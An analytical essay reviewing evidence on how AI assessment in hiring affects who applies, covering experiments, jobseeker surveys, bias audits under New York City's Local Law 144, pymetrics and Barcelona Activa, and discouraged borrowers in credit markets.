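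When Irlenbusch and colleagues compared non-competitive women's GPT scores with those of each group of men, the p-values were just under 0.1. That is surprisingly weak evidence for a gap of about 1.4 points between groups of this size, so the figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

The people who stayed away when GPT judged alone were not clearly weaker candidates. Applicants in each group had a better chance of winning than non-applicants, by between 1 and 6 points, but none of these gaps was statistically significant after adjusting for maths performance and willingness to take risks. This result is closest to the case in which typical candidates leave. A more direct test would have looked only at the people who applied to the human but not to GPT. Irlenbusch and colleagues had the data for this test but report only the broader comparison.

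It is also unclear why people avoided GPT. All four groups expected it to score them 0.6 to 0.8 points lower than a human would, but lowering everyone's score equally would not have changed anyone's rank.

Irlenbusch and colleagues added participants' expectations and attitudes to their statistical model, found that the effect of AI stayed the same, and concluded that competitive people's indifference to AI is a stable trait. But the effect was almost certain to stay the same, because they modeled each person's beliefs as fixed across all four decisions, and fixed beliefs can't explain why the same person decided differently from one decision to the next.

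### A web developer job where AI kept more women

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, had earlier found a very different pattern with a real vacancy. All three later worked on the Hirevue trial. Between November 2021 and February 2022, they advertised for a web developer on American job sites. They received 726 initial applications, 76% of them from men, and invited every applicant to a written online interview. Applicants answered five standard questions in a chat window, typing 50 to 150 words for each.

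Some applicants, chosen at random, read in their invitation that AI software would evaluate their answers. The rest read that an in-person hiring team would. The questions and the website were the same for everyone. Everyone who dropped out did so before starting the interview.

When applicants expected human evaluators, 60% of men and 52% of women completed the interview. When they expected AI, about 48% of men and 69% of women did. The gap reversed, from 9 points in men's favour to about 22 points in women's, though Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci describe this as AI reducing the gender gap in completion. Women made up 22% of those who finished in the human group and 29% in the AI group, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.11).

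AI assessment did not raise the completion rate overall. The rate was 58% with human evaluators and 53% with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. The people who finished had similar qualifications in both groups.

The published percentages suggest that only about 50 of the 726 participants were women who learned that AI would assess them, and that eight or nine more of these women finished than would have at the human group's rate. The estimated gain for women is 18 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. It falls to 15 points, with weaker statistical support, after adjusting for training, experience and other characteristics.

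To find out why women might prefer AI, the researchers surveyed 129 other people in the American technology sector. Women were 12 points more likely to expect bias against themselves from a hiring team than from AI (p = 0.05), while men expected about the same from both. Both men and women thought an employer using AI would have more applicants, so worries about competition don't explain why they reacted differently.

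In a second survey, of people who had completed the interview, women assessed by AI and women assessed by humans were about equally likely to report concern about bias. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci interpret this as a sign that women who expected bias from the hiring team had already dropped out. That is plausible, but the two surveys covered different people, and these applicants answered after seeing the interview. The second survey also left out the women who never started the interview, whose answers could have settled the question.

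Women had some reason to expect human bias here. In a second experiment, 507 people from the technology industry, most with hiring experience, rated a sample of the completed applications. They scored women about 3 points lower than men on a 100-point scale when first names were visible (p = 0.03), but the gap disappeared when the researchers hid the names. The AI's scores for men and women were similar, and showing these scores to the evaluators reduced the gap to about 1 point, which was no longer statistically significant.

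These women's fear was at least partly justified, so reassuring them about the hiring team would have been the wrong response.

The surveys are less useful for explaining why the men's completion rate fell by 13 points. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci speculate that some men may expect to charm a human recruiter. An employer that cares only about the share of women would welcome the result, but one that wants as many good applicants as possible would notice that it lost more men than it gained women.

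### Why the findings differ

The results for men are consistent across the two experiments, and in both, fewer people overall went ahead when AI was the judge. For women, the plausible range is a drop of 1 to 8 points in the British experiment and a rise of 2 to 34 points in the American one. These ranges don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

But chance could have exaggerated the American result. The AI group included so few women that an effect of less than about 16 points would not have been statistically significant. When only large effects can reach significance, the ones that do tend to be overestimates.

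| Experiment | What people decided | Change for women under AI | Change for men under AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irlenbusch and colleagues | Whether to apply for £16 or take £4 | −5 points | −3 points |
| Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci | Whether to complete a written interview | +18 points | −13 points |
| Hirevue trial | Whether to complete a recorded interview | −3 points for everyone, not significant | No detectable difference from women |

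The Hirevue trial is the best check available, because more than 1,000 women were invited to a recorded interview. Avery and colleagues found no sign that men and women in the trial responded differently to AI assessment. A difference of 30 points, the size of the one in the web developer experiment, would have been very hard to miss.

This makes it difficult to attribute the disagreement to the setting. Someone may be more willing to put up with an assessor they dislike when a real job is at stake than when £16 is, but the Hirevue trial also used real vacancies, and AI assessment didn't help to keep women there. Women might also expect more bias in web development, which is male-dominated, than in adding numbers for Prolific, but the Hirevue trial recruited programmers and web designers, also in the United States. When Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci surveyed 124 people outside the technology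 sector, women there too expected more bias from humans than from AI.

What applicants knew may have mattered more. Everyone in the British experiment considered a human and GPT one after the other, which encourages people to compare them. A real jobseeker usually hears about only one process, as the web developer applicants did, and might not think much about the assessor. Showing people both options could make a mild preference look stronger in both men and women, but this doesn't explain why women in the American experiment responded in the opposite way.

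A better explanation is that women's reaction to AI depends on who would otherwise judge them. In the web developer experiment, women were less likely than men to go ahead when the evaluators were human, and human evaluators marked them down. AI gave women a way to avoid that. In the British experiment, women applied to human evaluators as often as men did, and humans gave both sexes about the same scores. If women there expected no bias from people, they had little to gain from switching to software and could still dislike being judged by it.

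Other experiments also suggest that how an assessor treats gender matters more than whether it is a machine. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Debiasing on Applicant Quality*, Awad, Balafoutas and colleagues (2023) asked a representative sample of 1,002 Americans to decide whether to apply for competitive jobs under different evaluators. Replacing a human with AI did not change the share of women who applied or the quality of applicants. Removing bias from the evaluation raised women's share without reducing the number of strong applicants, whether the evaluator was human or AI.

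In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler had participants in the role of workers decide whether a human manager or an algorithm would choose between them and a rival. Workers picked the algorithm more often when they knew that it ignored gender than when it used gender to predict performance. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make them favor it more. Every worker was a candidate whichever judge they chose, so the experiment measures which judge people prefer and can't show whether anyone would have decided not to apply.

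Irlenbusch and colleagues, by contrast, found no effect when they varied whether evaluators would see an applicant's gender. For women, the estimated effect of disclosing it was between 0 and 2.4 points, depending on who judged, with margins of error of about 7 points. The two findings are compatible, because knowing that an evaluator will see one's gender is a weaker threat than knowing that a formula uses it to predict how well one will do. Also, if people in the British experiment didn't expect bias, hiding their gender would not have reassured them.

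*Inclusive AI in hiring* (Ip, 2025) used mock labour markets to compare several ways of removing gender bias from an algorithm. Participants rated algorithms that had no information about gender as the fairest, but algorithms that guaranteed men and women an equal chance of success attracted the most women. An employer that chose the method people rated fairest would therefore not have chosen the one that attracted the most women.

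Human bias doesn't fully explain the difference. Women in the Hirevue trial worked in similar fields, and the recruiters rated them lower than the AI did. A hiring team would also see or hear each applicant, so anyone worried about sexism should have found AI at least as attractive as in the written interview. Yet the women showed no preference for AI. Opinions of AI may have changed between early 2022 and 2024, as ChatGPT became widely used, or applicants may have disliked being recorded so much that they hardly cared whether AI or people assessed them. Neither experiment tested these possibilities. On the present evidence, an employer can't assume that AI assessment will attract women or drive them away.

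### Polls suggest far more reluctance

Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's reluctance to rely on algorithms even when the algorithms outperform humans. This reluctance is common in surveys about hiring. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions.

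If people acted on that answer, employers that use AI would lose most of their applicants, but in the British experiment GPT put off about 12% of the people who would have applied to a human. In the Hirevue trial, the estimated loss from AI assessment was about 7%, and the true loss may have been zero.

One reason for the difference is that people can tell a pollster they disapprove without consequence, whereas a jobseeker who boycotts employers for using AI may have few left to apply to. Another is that people have many reasons for not wanting to apply. If Irlenbusch and colleagues had offered participants only GPT as a judge, they would have seen 71% take the £4 and might have blamed the AI. Because they also offered a human judge, they knew that 67% would have taken the money anyway.

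In June 2026 Wang and colleagues got milder answers when they asked 1,919 American jobseekers how likely they were to apply to employers that use AI in hiring. The average was 3.24 on a five-point scale, a little above the midpoint. This doesn't prove that attitudes have softened since 2023, because the participants came from Prolific, were all looking for work and answered a different question. Three-quarters of them believed that AI had already evaluated them.

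Jobseekers can also apply to an employer whose methods they object to. When asked whether an employer had the right to decide by AI, participants gave an average rating of 2.85, just below the midpoint. About 8% doubted that the practice was legitimate but still intended to apply. A large number of applications is therefore poor evidence that applicants approve of how an employer will judge them.

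### Appeals, opt-outs and audits

Wang and colleagues also studied what would make AI hiring more acceptable. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature matters. Each participant saw eight pairs of hiring systems and picked the one in each pair they would rather be evaluated by.

The systems differed in who made the decision and in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). Some gave a meaningful explanation of the decision, and some had been through an independent bias audit. Some let applicants ask for a human from the start, which Wang and colleagues call an opt-out. Others let rejected applicants appeal to a human.

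| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that people choose it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Appeal to a human after rejection | 15.6 points |
| Opt-out to a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
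| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

Putting a human in charge mattered about as much as preventing the wrongful rejection of one in five qualified applicants. The bias audit mattered least, although New York City requires one for some hiring tools. One likely reason is that an audit checks for differences between groups and gives an individual applicant no recourse if the system gets her case wrong.

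The main aim was to learn why people value these safeguards. If they want an appeal because it can correct mistakes, they should value it more when the system makes more mistakes. But they valued it practically the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants, a difference of 0.1 points, give or take about 2. The value of the opt-out and the audit also changed little, and all of the changes were within the 5 points that Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as negligible. They conclude that applicants value procedure partly for its own sake, perhaps because it shows respect.

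That may be right, but participants comparing two lists of six features might instead have simply preferred the one with more safeguards marked "available", without working out how the safeguards interact. Another result fits this explanation. A human who decides after seeing an AI's suggestions can accept a good applicant the AI would have rejected, but a human who sees only the people who passed an AI screen cannot. If participants were thinking about errors, this difference should have mattered more to them as wrongful rejections became more common. But they preferred the first arrangement by only 3 points, and the margin hardly changed with the error rate.

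Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that participants might doubt that an appeal would work in a system that makes many mistakes, or take the offer of one as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. The description didn't say how well the appeal worked, and using it required nothing of participants, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail.

These preferences can't be converted into numbers of applicants. Participants had to choose between two systems and couldn't refuse both, so even a small preference could decide the choice. The British experiment gives some idea of how much this matters. Giving a human the final say instead of GPT alone raised applications by 2.4 points, while a similar change raised the chance that Wang's participants would choose a system by 28.7 points. An employer that added a right of appeal should expect applications to rise by much less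 than 15.6 points, and perhaps not to rise unless the job advertisement mentioned the appeal.

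## Three audits of hiring systems and the people they counted

Researchers running an experiment can track who drops out, but auditors of real hiring systems usually have to work with whatever the employer or its software vendor saved. What they can find depends on where in the hiring process those records begin. Under New York City's law on hiring tools, auditors start from submitted applications. A study of the vendor pymetrics starts from completed tests, and an audit of Barcelona's employment agency starts from registrations in a database.

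### The ratios New York City requires

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, bans employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations an audit must include.

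If a tool decides who moves forward, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. In the city's worked example, the tool advances 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.979. If a tool only produces scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group scoring above the median for the whole sample. Auditors must calculate these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

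Both rates cover only candidates, whom the rule defines as people who have applied for a specific position by submitting the required materials in the employer's required format. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says employers need no audit for a tool that scans a bank of CVs, contacts potential candidates or invites people to apply. The law therefore doesn't cover software that determines who hears about a job.

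People who don't apply can still change the scoring rate, because the median depends on who is in the sample. Suppose 100 men and 100 women would get the same spread of scores. If they all apply, half of each group scores above the median, and the ratio of women's scoring rate to men's is 1.00. If the 40 highest-scoring women don't apply, the median falls. Men's scoring rate rises to 60%, women's drops to 33%, and the ratio falls to 0.56, even though the tool scores the remaining applicants as before.

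It is less clear whether an audit would count people who apply and then abandon a recorded interview, as 60% of those invited did in the Hirevue trial. The denominator of the rule's selection rate is everyone in a group who applied, which would include them. But auditors normally have to use data collected while the tool was assessing candidates, and a tool that scores interviews has no data on people who never recorded one. An auditor who gets the file from the vendor, as in the city's example, could easily leave them out.

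Employers must give the required notice at least ten business days before using the tool, and they can do so in the job advertisement or on their careers page. Jobseekers may therefore learn about the software before deciding whether to apply. If the notice puts people off, as disclosure did in the Stanford experiment on job matching, the published ratios will not show it, because the audit counts only those who apply.

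### Groups missing from the ratios

The city took its categories from the federal form on which American employers report the make-up of their workforce. The categories cover sex, race and ethnicity, so the law requires no ratio for age or disability. Auditors may also exclude from the ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they explain why and publish its numbers. In the city's example, the 41 Native American applicants are about 1.6% of the total, so an auditor could have left them out of the ratios.

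Another 250 people in that example have an unknown sex or race. The summary must state how many there are, but the ratios exclude them, and the city does not let auditors infer their sex or race.

Local Law 144 sets no passing score for audits and requires no action if the results look bad. In one of the city's examples, a tool scores "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. That is far below four-fifths, but it is based on 12 applicants, three of whom scored above the median. The employer could keep using the tool under this law, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

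### Few employers publish audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found that about 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit. According to Galdón-Clavell, 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8.

A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. Consumer Reports points out in *New Research* that companies largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that gives a score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion can argue that it needs no audit.

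This makes the 96% hard to interpret. An employer whose audit turned out badly has good reason to drop the tool, or to conclude that the law never covered it, before publishing the results. The published audits may have the same flaw as the applicant files behind them, in that the most important cases are the most likely to be missing.

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. State auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the city had found only one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. As a result, applicants often don't know that AI is screening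 them.

Complaints are a poor substitute for inspections here. The city tells complainants to include the tool's name and type, which people can't do if they were never told about the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the Comptroller also criticised how the city handled the complaints it received.

The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In November 2026 the law firm WilmerHale told clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has a new commissioner and more money. The department enforces many other laws, so hiring tools may not be a priority. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study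 of how such tools affect employees.

### Four million applications, one position at a time

For the pymetrics study, Bommasani and Bana obtained the vendor's own records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering 1,746 positions at 156 employers, so they didn't depend on employers volunteering their results. After applying for one of these jobs, people played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model trained on how the employer's existing staff played the games then either recommended the applicant or didn't. Employers usually reject applicants who aren't recommended.

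The researchers removed unscored applications, so they counted only people who had finished the games and received a score. This leaves out anyone who applied but gave up during the first game, and anyone who read about the games and didn't apply. The researchers report that cleaning the data had little effect, which could mean that few people gave up or that pymetrics kept few records of those who did.

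Employees of pymetrics had earlier pooled applications across positions and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. Bommasani and Bana also found no such gap when they pooled the applications. They then examined each position separately and counted an adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to White applicants | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Group's applications that went to those positions |
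|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% | 25.87% |

*The analysis by position covers positions with at least 30 applicants who reported their race.*

Pooling hides these positions because a group's good results in one job offset its bad results in another. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of two jobs. For the first job, a model recommends 40 Black and 60 White applicants, a ratio of 0.67. For the second, it recommends 60 Black and 50 White applicants. Overall, it recommends 100 of 200 Black applicants and 110 of 200 White ones, a ratio of 0.91, which looks acceptable. But the results for the second job don't help the Black applicants who wanted the first.

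If Black and Asian applicants to the positions with adverse impact had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black jobseekers and 29,320 from Asian jobseekers would have been recommended. Black women fared even worse, with about 44% of their applications going to positions that had an adverse impact on them, though comparisons by gender alone revealed very little.

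New York's rules allow the kind of pooling that concealed this. The city's example merges a vendor's data from several employers, and its guidance doesn't require those employers to be hiring for similar jobs. Bommasani and Bana recommend measuring each position separately. That works for pymetrics, whose positions attracted 2,404 applications on average, but many employers get far fewer per position. In a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, the hospital group NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in a year, or about 29 per position, which is too few to test most groups usefully. An auditor there could combine postings for the same job, which is still much narrower than pooling data from all of a vendor's clients.

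Adverse impact does not prove that a model was unfair or illegal. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the games predicted job performance. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the true figures could differ.

Pymetrics tries to remove such gaps from each model before an employer uses it, so it is puzzling that they appeared in real hiring. The applicants may have differed from the people on whom the company tested its models. If so, some of the adverse impact would depend on who applied as well as on the scoring, and the study cannot separate the two.

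### Rejected everywhere

Bommasani and Bana also followed individuals across employers. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. Pymetrics rejected about 42% of applications overall, so if each decision were independent, roughly 3% would be rejected all four times.

Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% whom pymetrics rejected all ten times were about 21 people. By the same rough calculation, chance alone would produce fewer than one such person.

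Part of the reason is that pymetrics kept people's results. Twelve of the games were the same for every job, and an applicant could play them only once every 330 days. A bad result in January would count in every pymetrics application until December. Some employers shared a model, so someone who applied to two of them was certain to get the same score both times.

The researchers argue that employers' rejections become more alike when they rely on one vendor. They compare pymetrics with an experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what would be expected by chance. But the experimenters had designed the fictitious CVs to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so independent recruiters who valued the same qualities would also reject some of the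 same people. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the pattern comes from sharing a vendor.

The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models to see whether any applicant would be rejected by all of them. Every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52. People who gave up after a rejection, believing that every model would turn them down, would usually have been wrong, though many of the jobs they would have been recommended for may have been in another country or a field that didn't interest them.

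Bommasani and Bana warn that repeated rejection may discourage people from looking for work, but they did not test this, and the published figures can't settle it. About 84% of people applied through pymetrics only once, and the paper doesn't break this down by whether they received a recommendation. The figures for ten applications help little because they cover only people who kept applying, while anyone who gave up after three rejections is counted among those who applied three times.

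The underlying records could allow a better test, since they contain dates, scores and an identifier for each person. A researcher could compare people who scored just under the 0.5 cut-off for a recommendation with people who scored just over it, and count how many in each group applied again. The two groups should otherwise be very similar.

Even that comparison could mislead, because some people just above the cutoff will have got the job and stopped looking, which could make rejected people seem more persistent. It would also miss applications to employers that didn't use pymetrics. The researchers' access to the data ended on December 31, 2025, so anyone who wants to try the comparison would probably need a new agreement with the vendor.

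### Barcelona's wider audit

Galdón-Clavell's audit of the employment agency Barcelona Activa examines more than New York requires of its auditors. The audit begins when a jobseeker registers and follows seven stages, from the employer's vacancy to the handover of a shortlist. It covers searches by the agency's staff as well as the software they use.

Overall, men and women did about equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting looked different when Galdón-Clavell separated the jobs by pay and hours.

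| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women were at a disadvantage for full-time and better-paid jobs but not for part-time and low-paid ones. The agency also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries averaging €1,147 a year less than those for men, and a gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors.

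Galdón-Clavell says the overall figures masked these disparities. Pooling the data explains only part of the discrepancy, because the reassuring figure is about hiring and the worrying ones are about shortlisting. The hiring figure is also less reliable, since Barcelona Activa doesn't systematically collect information on what employers do with its shortlists. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of 2022 alone would have missed most of the earlier difference.

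The disparities do not show who or what caused them. Staff can filter candidates by sex and age on the platform, for example, but nobody records when they do. The file also lacks candidates' qualifications, skills and experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare equally qualified men and women.

According to Galdón-Clavell, the system would have passed the kind of audit New York requires, which would have been based on the overall figures. New York might not even have required an audit, because the people in the file had registered with the agency but had not applied for specific positions.

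Registration comes before application, but counting from there still misses people who never signed up. Comparing the data with the city's labour force partly corrects for this, and it revealed that no one over 55 appeared. Galdón-Clavell suggests that outreach may have failed, that these people may have been excluded, or that someone may have cut them from the data. A count of exactly zero seems more likely to come from a cut-off in the software or the file than from thousands of separate choices, but the audit could not establish the cause.

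The labour force survey used as the benchmark counts only people who have a job or are looking for one, so it also omits those who have given up looking. An older worker who stopped searching because no agency ever put her forward would be missing from both the file and the population that Galdón-Clavell compared it with.

### Blind and low-vision jobseekers

None of the three audits includes a ratio for disabled people. New York's rule doesn't require one, and the Barcelona and pymetrics analyses had no measure of disability. Evidence about disabled jobseekers therefore tends to come from asking them.

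*AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is based on Zoom interviews with 17 people, each lasting about an hour, between June and September 2024. The researchers recruited participants through social media, personal referrals and mailing lists for users of screen readers (software that reads a screen aloud). Ten participants were unemployed and seven had jobs. The researchers then sorted the responses into themes.

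One theme is "strategic refusal." Most of the examples involve people who chose not to use AI tools in their own job search, although the phrase suggests declining to apply to employers that use AI. One participant avoided the tools on principle, because she didn't want employers to screen her with AI either. She worried that software would discard everyone who ticked a box saying they don't drive, whereas a person might still call her for an interview. Another had not found AI useful.

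Other accounts come closer to deterrence. A participant who found the job site Indeed hard to use relied almost entirely on LinkedIn, so she could easily miss jobs advertised only on Indeed. Another said that obstacles in an application form made them wonder what working for the employer would be like. In the earlier formula, the form raised the burden of applying and lowered the apparent value of the job. Neither effect requires AI. Imteyaz and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 28% of blind and low-vision jobseekers could complete applications on their own.

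AI also helped some participants apply. One pasted job descriptions into a word-cloud generator, which counts how often each word appears, to find terms for a cover letter without listening for them in the whole text. Another photographed the computer screen with a phone so an AI app could describe where the cursor was on an inaccessible form. An employer that received the finished form would not know how much work it had taken.

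A study like this can show that a barrier exists and how people deal with it. One person who can't use a form is enough to show that the form has a problem. But the study can't show how common the problem is, or how much worse it is for blind people than for sighted ones, because the researchers interviewed no sighted jobseekers. Participants also can't know why an employer rejected them. Several were sure that software had discarded their applications over missing keywords. This is plausible, but Imteyaz and colleagues couldn't check it without access to the employers' systems.

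No participant clearly refused to apply because of AI, but that doesn't mean much either. Even a random sample of 17 people would have about a 5% chance of missing a behaviour found in 16% of the population. This sample was not random. The participants were comfortable with technology and had searched for work online within the past year, so anyone whom inaccessible systems had driven out of the job market was unlikely to take part.

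### In defence of counting applicants

Auditors can reasonably defend counting only the people a tool assesses, because an outcome audit tests whether the tool selects some groups of those people less often than others. Employers can act on the result because they control the tool. They have much less control over who hears about a vacancy, wants the job or can get to work by bus.

Bommasani and Bana could identify some 40,000 additional applications that would have received a recommendation if recommendation rates had been equal, each with a date and a score. Nobody could produce a similar list of people who closed the page when they read about the games. Any estimate of their number would depend on assumptions about who was eligible and interested, which an employer's lawyers would dispute.

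This is a strong argument for outcome audits, and the pymetrics results show that even existing data can reveal much more than the usual pooled ratio does. But it does little to justify treating a good ratio as proof that hiring is fair.

Some of the missing people are also easier to count than the reply implies, because employers know whom they invited to an online assessment and many systems record where people leave a form. Imteyaz and colleagues suggest treating frequent drop-offs at a particular step as a sign that the step may be inaccessible. Counting from the invitation instead of the finished test would still miss people who never applied, but it would not require guesses about the eligible population.

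## People who do not seek credit because they expect refusal

Credit surveys regularly identify discouraged borrowers, meaning people or firms that want credit but do not apply because they expect a refusal. Employers, by contrast, have no routine way to find out who thought about applying for a job and decided against it.

Kon and Storey set out the usual theory in 2003, and most later work applied it to small firms. Ladeira (2023), in *Discouragement in Consumer Credit Markets*, adapts it to households. In the basic version, borrowers know how creditworthy they are, but banks judge this imperfectly and turn down some good borrowers by mistake. Applying also takes time or money, or involves the discomfort of handing over private information. If applying is burdensome enough and the bank makes enough mistakes, some people the bank would have approved don't apply.

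In another version, banks judge borrowers correctly, but borrowers are unsure of their own creditworthiness. If we leave out the risk of bad treatment, the earlier formula implies that a borrower applies if the loan is worth at least c ÷ p to her. Suppose she puts the cost of applying at $40. If she thinks her chance of approval is 80%, she will apply for any loan worth at least $50 to her. If she thinks it is 10%, the loan has to be worth at least $400.

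The theory predicts that cheaper applications will bring in more borrowers of every kind, and that more accurate screening will bring in more of the creditworthy ones. Lenders that use software to decide quickly and consistently should therefore attract more applicants, as long as borrowers know the software is accurate.

### How many people hold back

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys around 1,300 American household heads about credit three times a year. Those who haven't applied for a loan in the past 12 months say why. They may not need one, or they may find applications too time-consuming, think interest rates are too high, not know how to apply, or believe a lender would turn them down. The usual definition of a discouraged borrower includes only people who give the last answer. It leaves out those who stayed away because of high rates, who Ladeira found made up about a quarter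 of the non-applicants who wanted credit.

The survey measure is also too broad for the theory. Kon and Storey's discouraged borrowers are people the bank would have approved, but the survey counts everyone who expects a refusal, including those the bank would have refused.

The share of discouraged borrowers rose from 5.5% in June 2024 (Derby, 2025) to 8.5% in February 2025, the highest since the survey began in 2013, according to *Americans see growing risk they'll get turned down for loans* (Tanzi, 2025). EMARKETER's *Rejection rates for new credit access tick upward* (2025) reports 8% for October 2025. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the rise from 2024 is probably real, but the small changes during 2025 may not be.

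In that October survey, lenders had refused 24.8% of recent applicants. PYMNTS's *Credit Applications Hit 3-Year Peak as Banks Slash Rejection Rates* (2026) reports that 41.4% of people had applied for any credit. Multiplying the two suggests that about 10% of everyone surveyed had applied and been refused. An audit of lenders' decisions would include those people but miss the 8% who held back from applying.

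The New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 16.1% in June 2026, down from 23.1% a year earlier, and the highest application rate since October 2021. People also thought refusal less likely for every type of credit than they had in February, so there may now be fewer discouraged borrowers. But most of the fall in the refusal rate came between October 2025 and February 2026. Each figure covers the previous 12 months, so those two surveys share eight months, which makes such a sudden drop surprising. Some of the drop may be due to chance differences in who was sampled.

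Estimates also depend heavily on how discouragement is defined. Using three national surveys, Ladeira estimated that between 13% and 18% of households were discouraged in 2019. Ladeira counts anyone who held back from applying for at least one type of credit, even if they applied for another, which probably explains part of the difference from the New York Fed's figures.

PYMNTS's *Fed Data Finds Consumers Want More Credit but Not More Cards* reports that 43% of people without an active credit card have never applied for one, and suggests that many are screening themselves out. Some surely are, but others may not want a card.

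### Would lenders have approved them?

Ladeira estimates that 44% of discouraged borrowers would have got a credit card if they had applied. If that is right, many people go without credit because they wrongly expect to be refused.

The estimate starts with people who did apply for a new card or a higher limit between 2014 and February 2020. Lenders refused about 20% of these applications. Ladeira fitted a statistical model to predict approval from characteristics such as income, age, home ownership, debt relative to income, and whether the person had recently fallen at least 30 days behind on a loan. To test the model, Ladeira repeatedly fitted it to half of the applicants and tried it on the other half. Given one approved and one refused applicant, the model ranked the approved one higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

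Ladeira then used the model to predict each discouraged borrower's chance of approval. Because lenders refused a fifth of applications, Ladeira set the cutoff a fifth of the way up the range of predictions, which was a 71% chance. Forty-four percent of the discouraged borrowers were above it.

That is not quite the share whom lenders would have approved, because it counts someone with a 72% chance as a certain approval and someone with a 70% chance as a certain refusal. From the published numbers, the model's predicted approval rate could be as low as 31%, if everyone above the 71% cutoff had a 71% chance and everyone below it had none. It could be as high as 84%, if everyone above the cutoff was certain of approval and everyone below it had a chance of just under 71%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a single figure without a cutoff.

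A bigger problem is that the method assumes lenders would treat discouraged borrowers like applicants with the same recorded characteristics. Lenders rely heavily on credit scores, but Ladeira's model doesn't include them and uses age and recent late payments as a substitute. Two 40-year-olds might have the same income and debts and no late payments in the past year, but one has a good score and the other has a poor one because of a default three years ago. The model could give them the same chance of approval, even though the one with the poor score is more likely to expect a refusal and to get one.

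In Ladeira's results, people who believed their credit score was below 620 were about 28 percentage points more likely to be discouraged than those who thought it was between 620 and 679, after adjusting for other characteristics. If those beliefs are roughly accurate, discouraged borrowers are riskier than the model estimates, and the 44% estimate is too high. Ladeira acknowledges that the substitutes for a credit score are imperfect. Adding whether people had reached the limit on an existing card lowered the estimate only to about 40%, which is reassuring, but this measure is also an imperfect substitute.

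A small number of discouraged borrowers also estimated their own chances of approval. Half put them at 10% or lower, and only about one in ten put them at 50% or higher. Either many people are far too pessimistic or the model overestimates their chances, and only lenders' decisions on real applications could show which.

Earlier findings are mixed. Ladeira notes that Jappelli, using American data from 1983, found that lenders would have refused most discouraged consumers. Two later studies found that a large share of discouraged firms were creditworthy.

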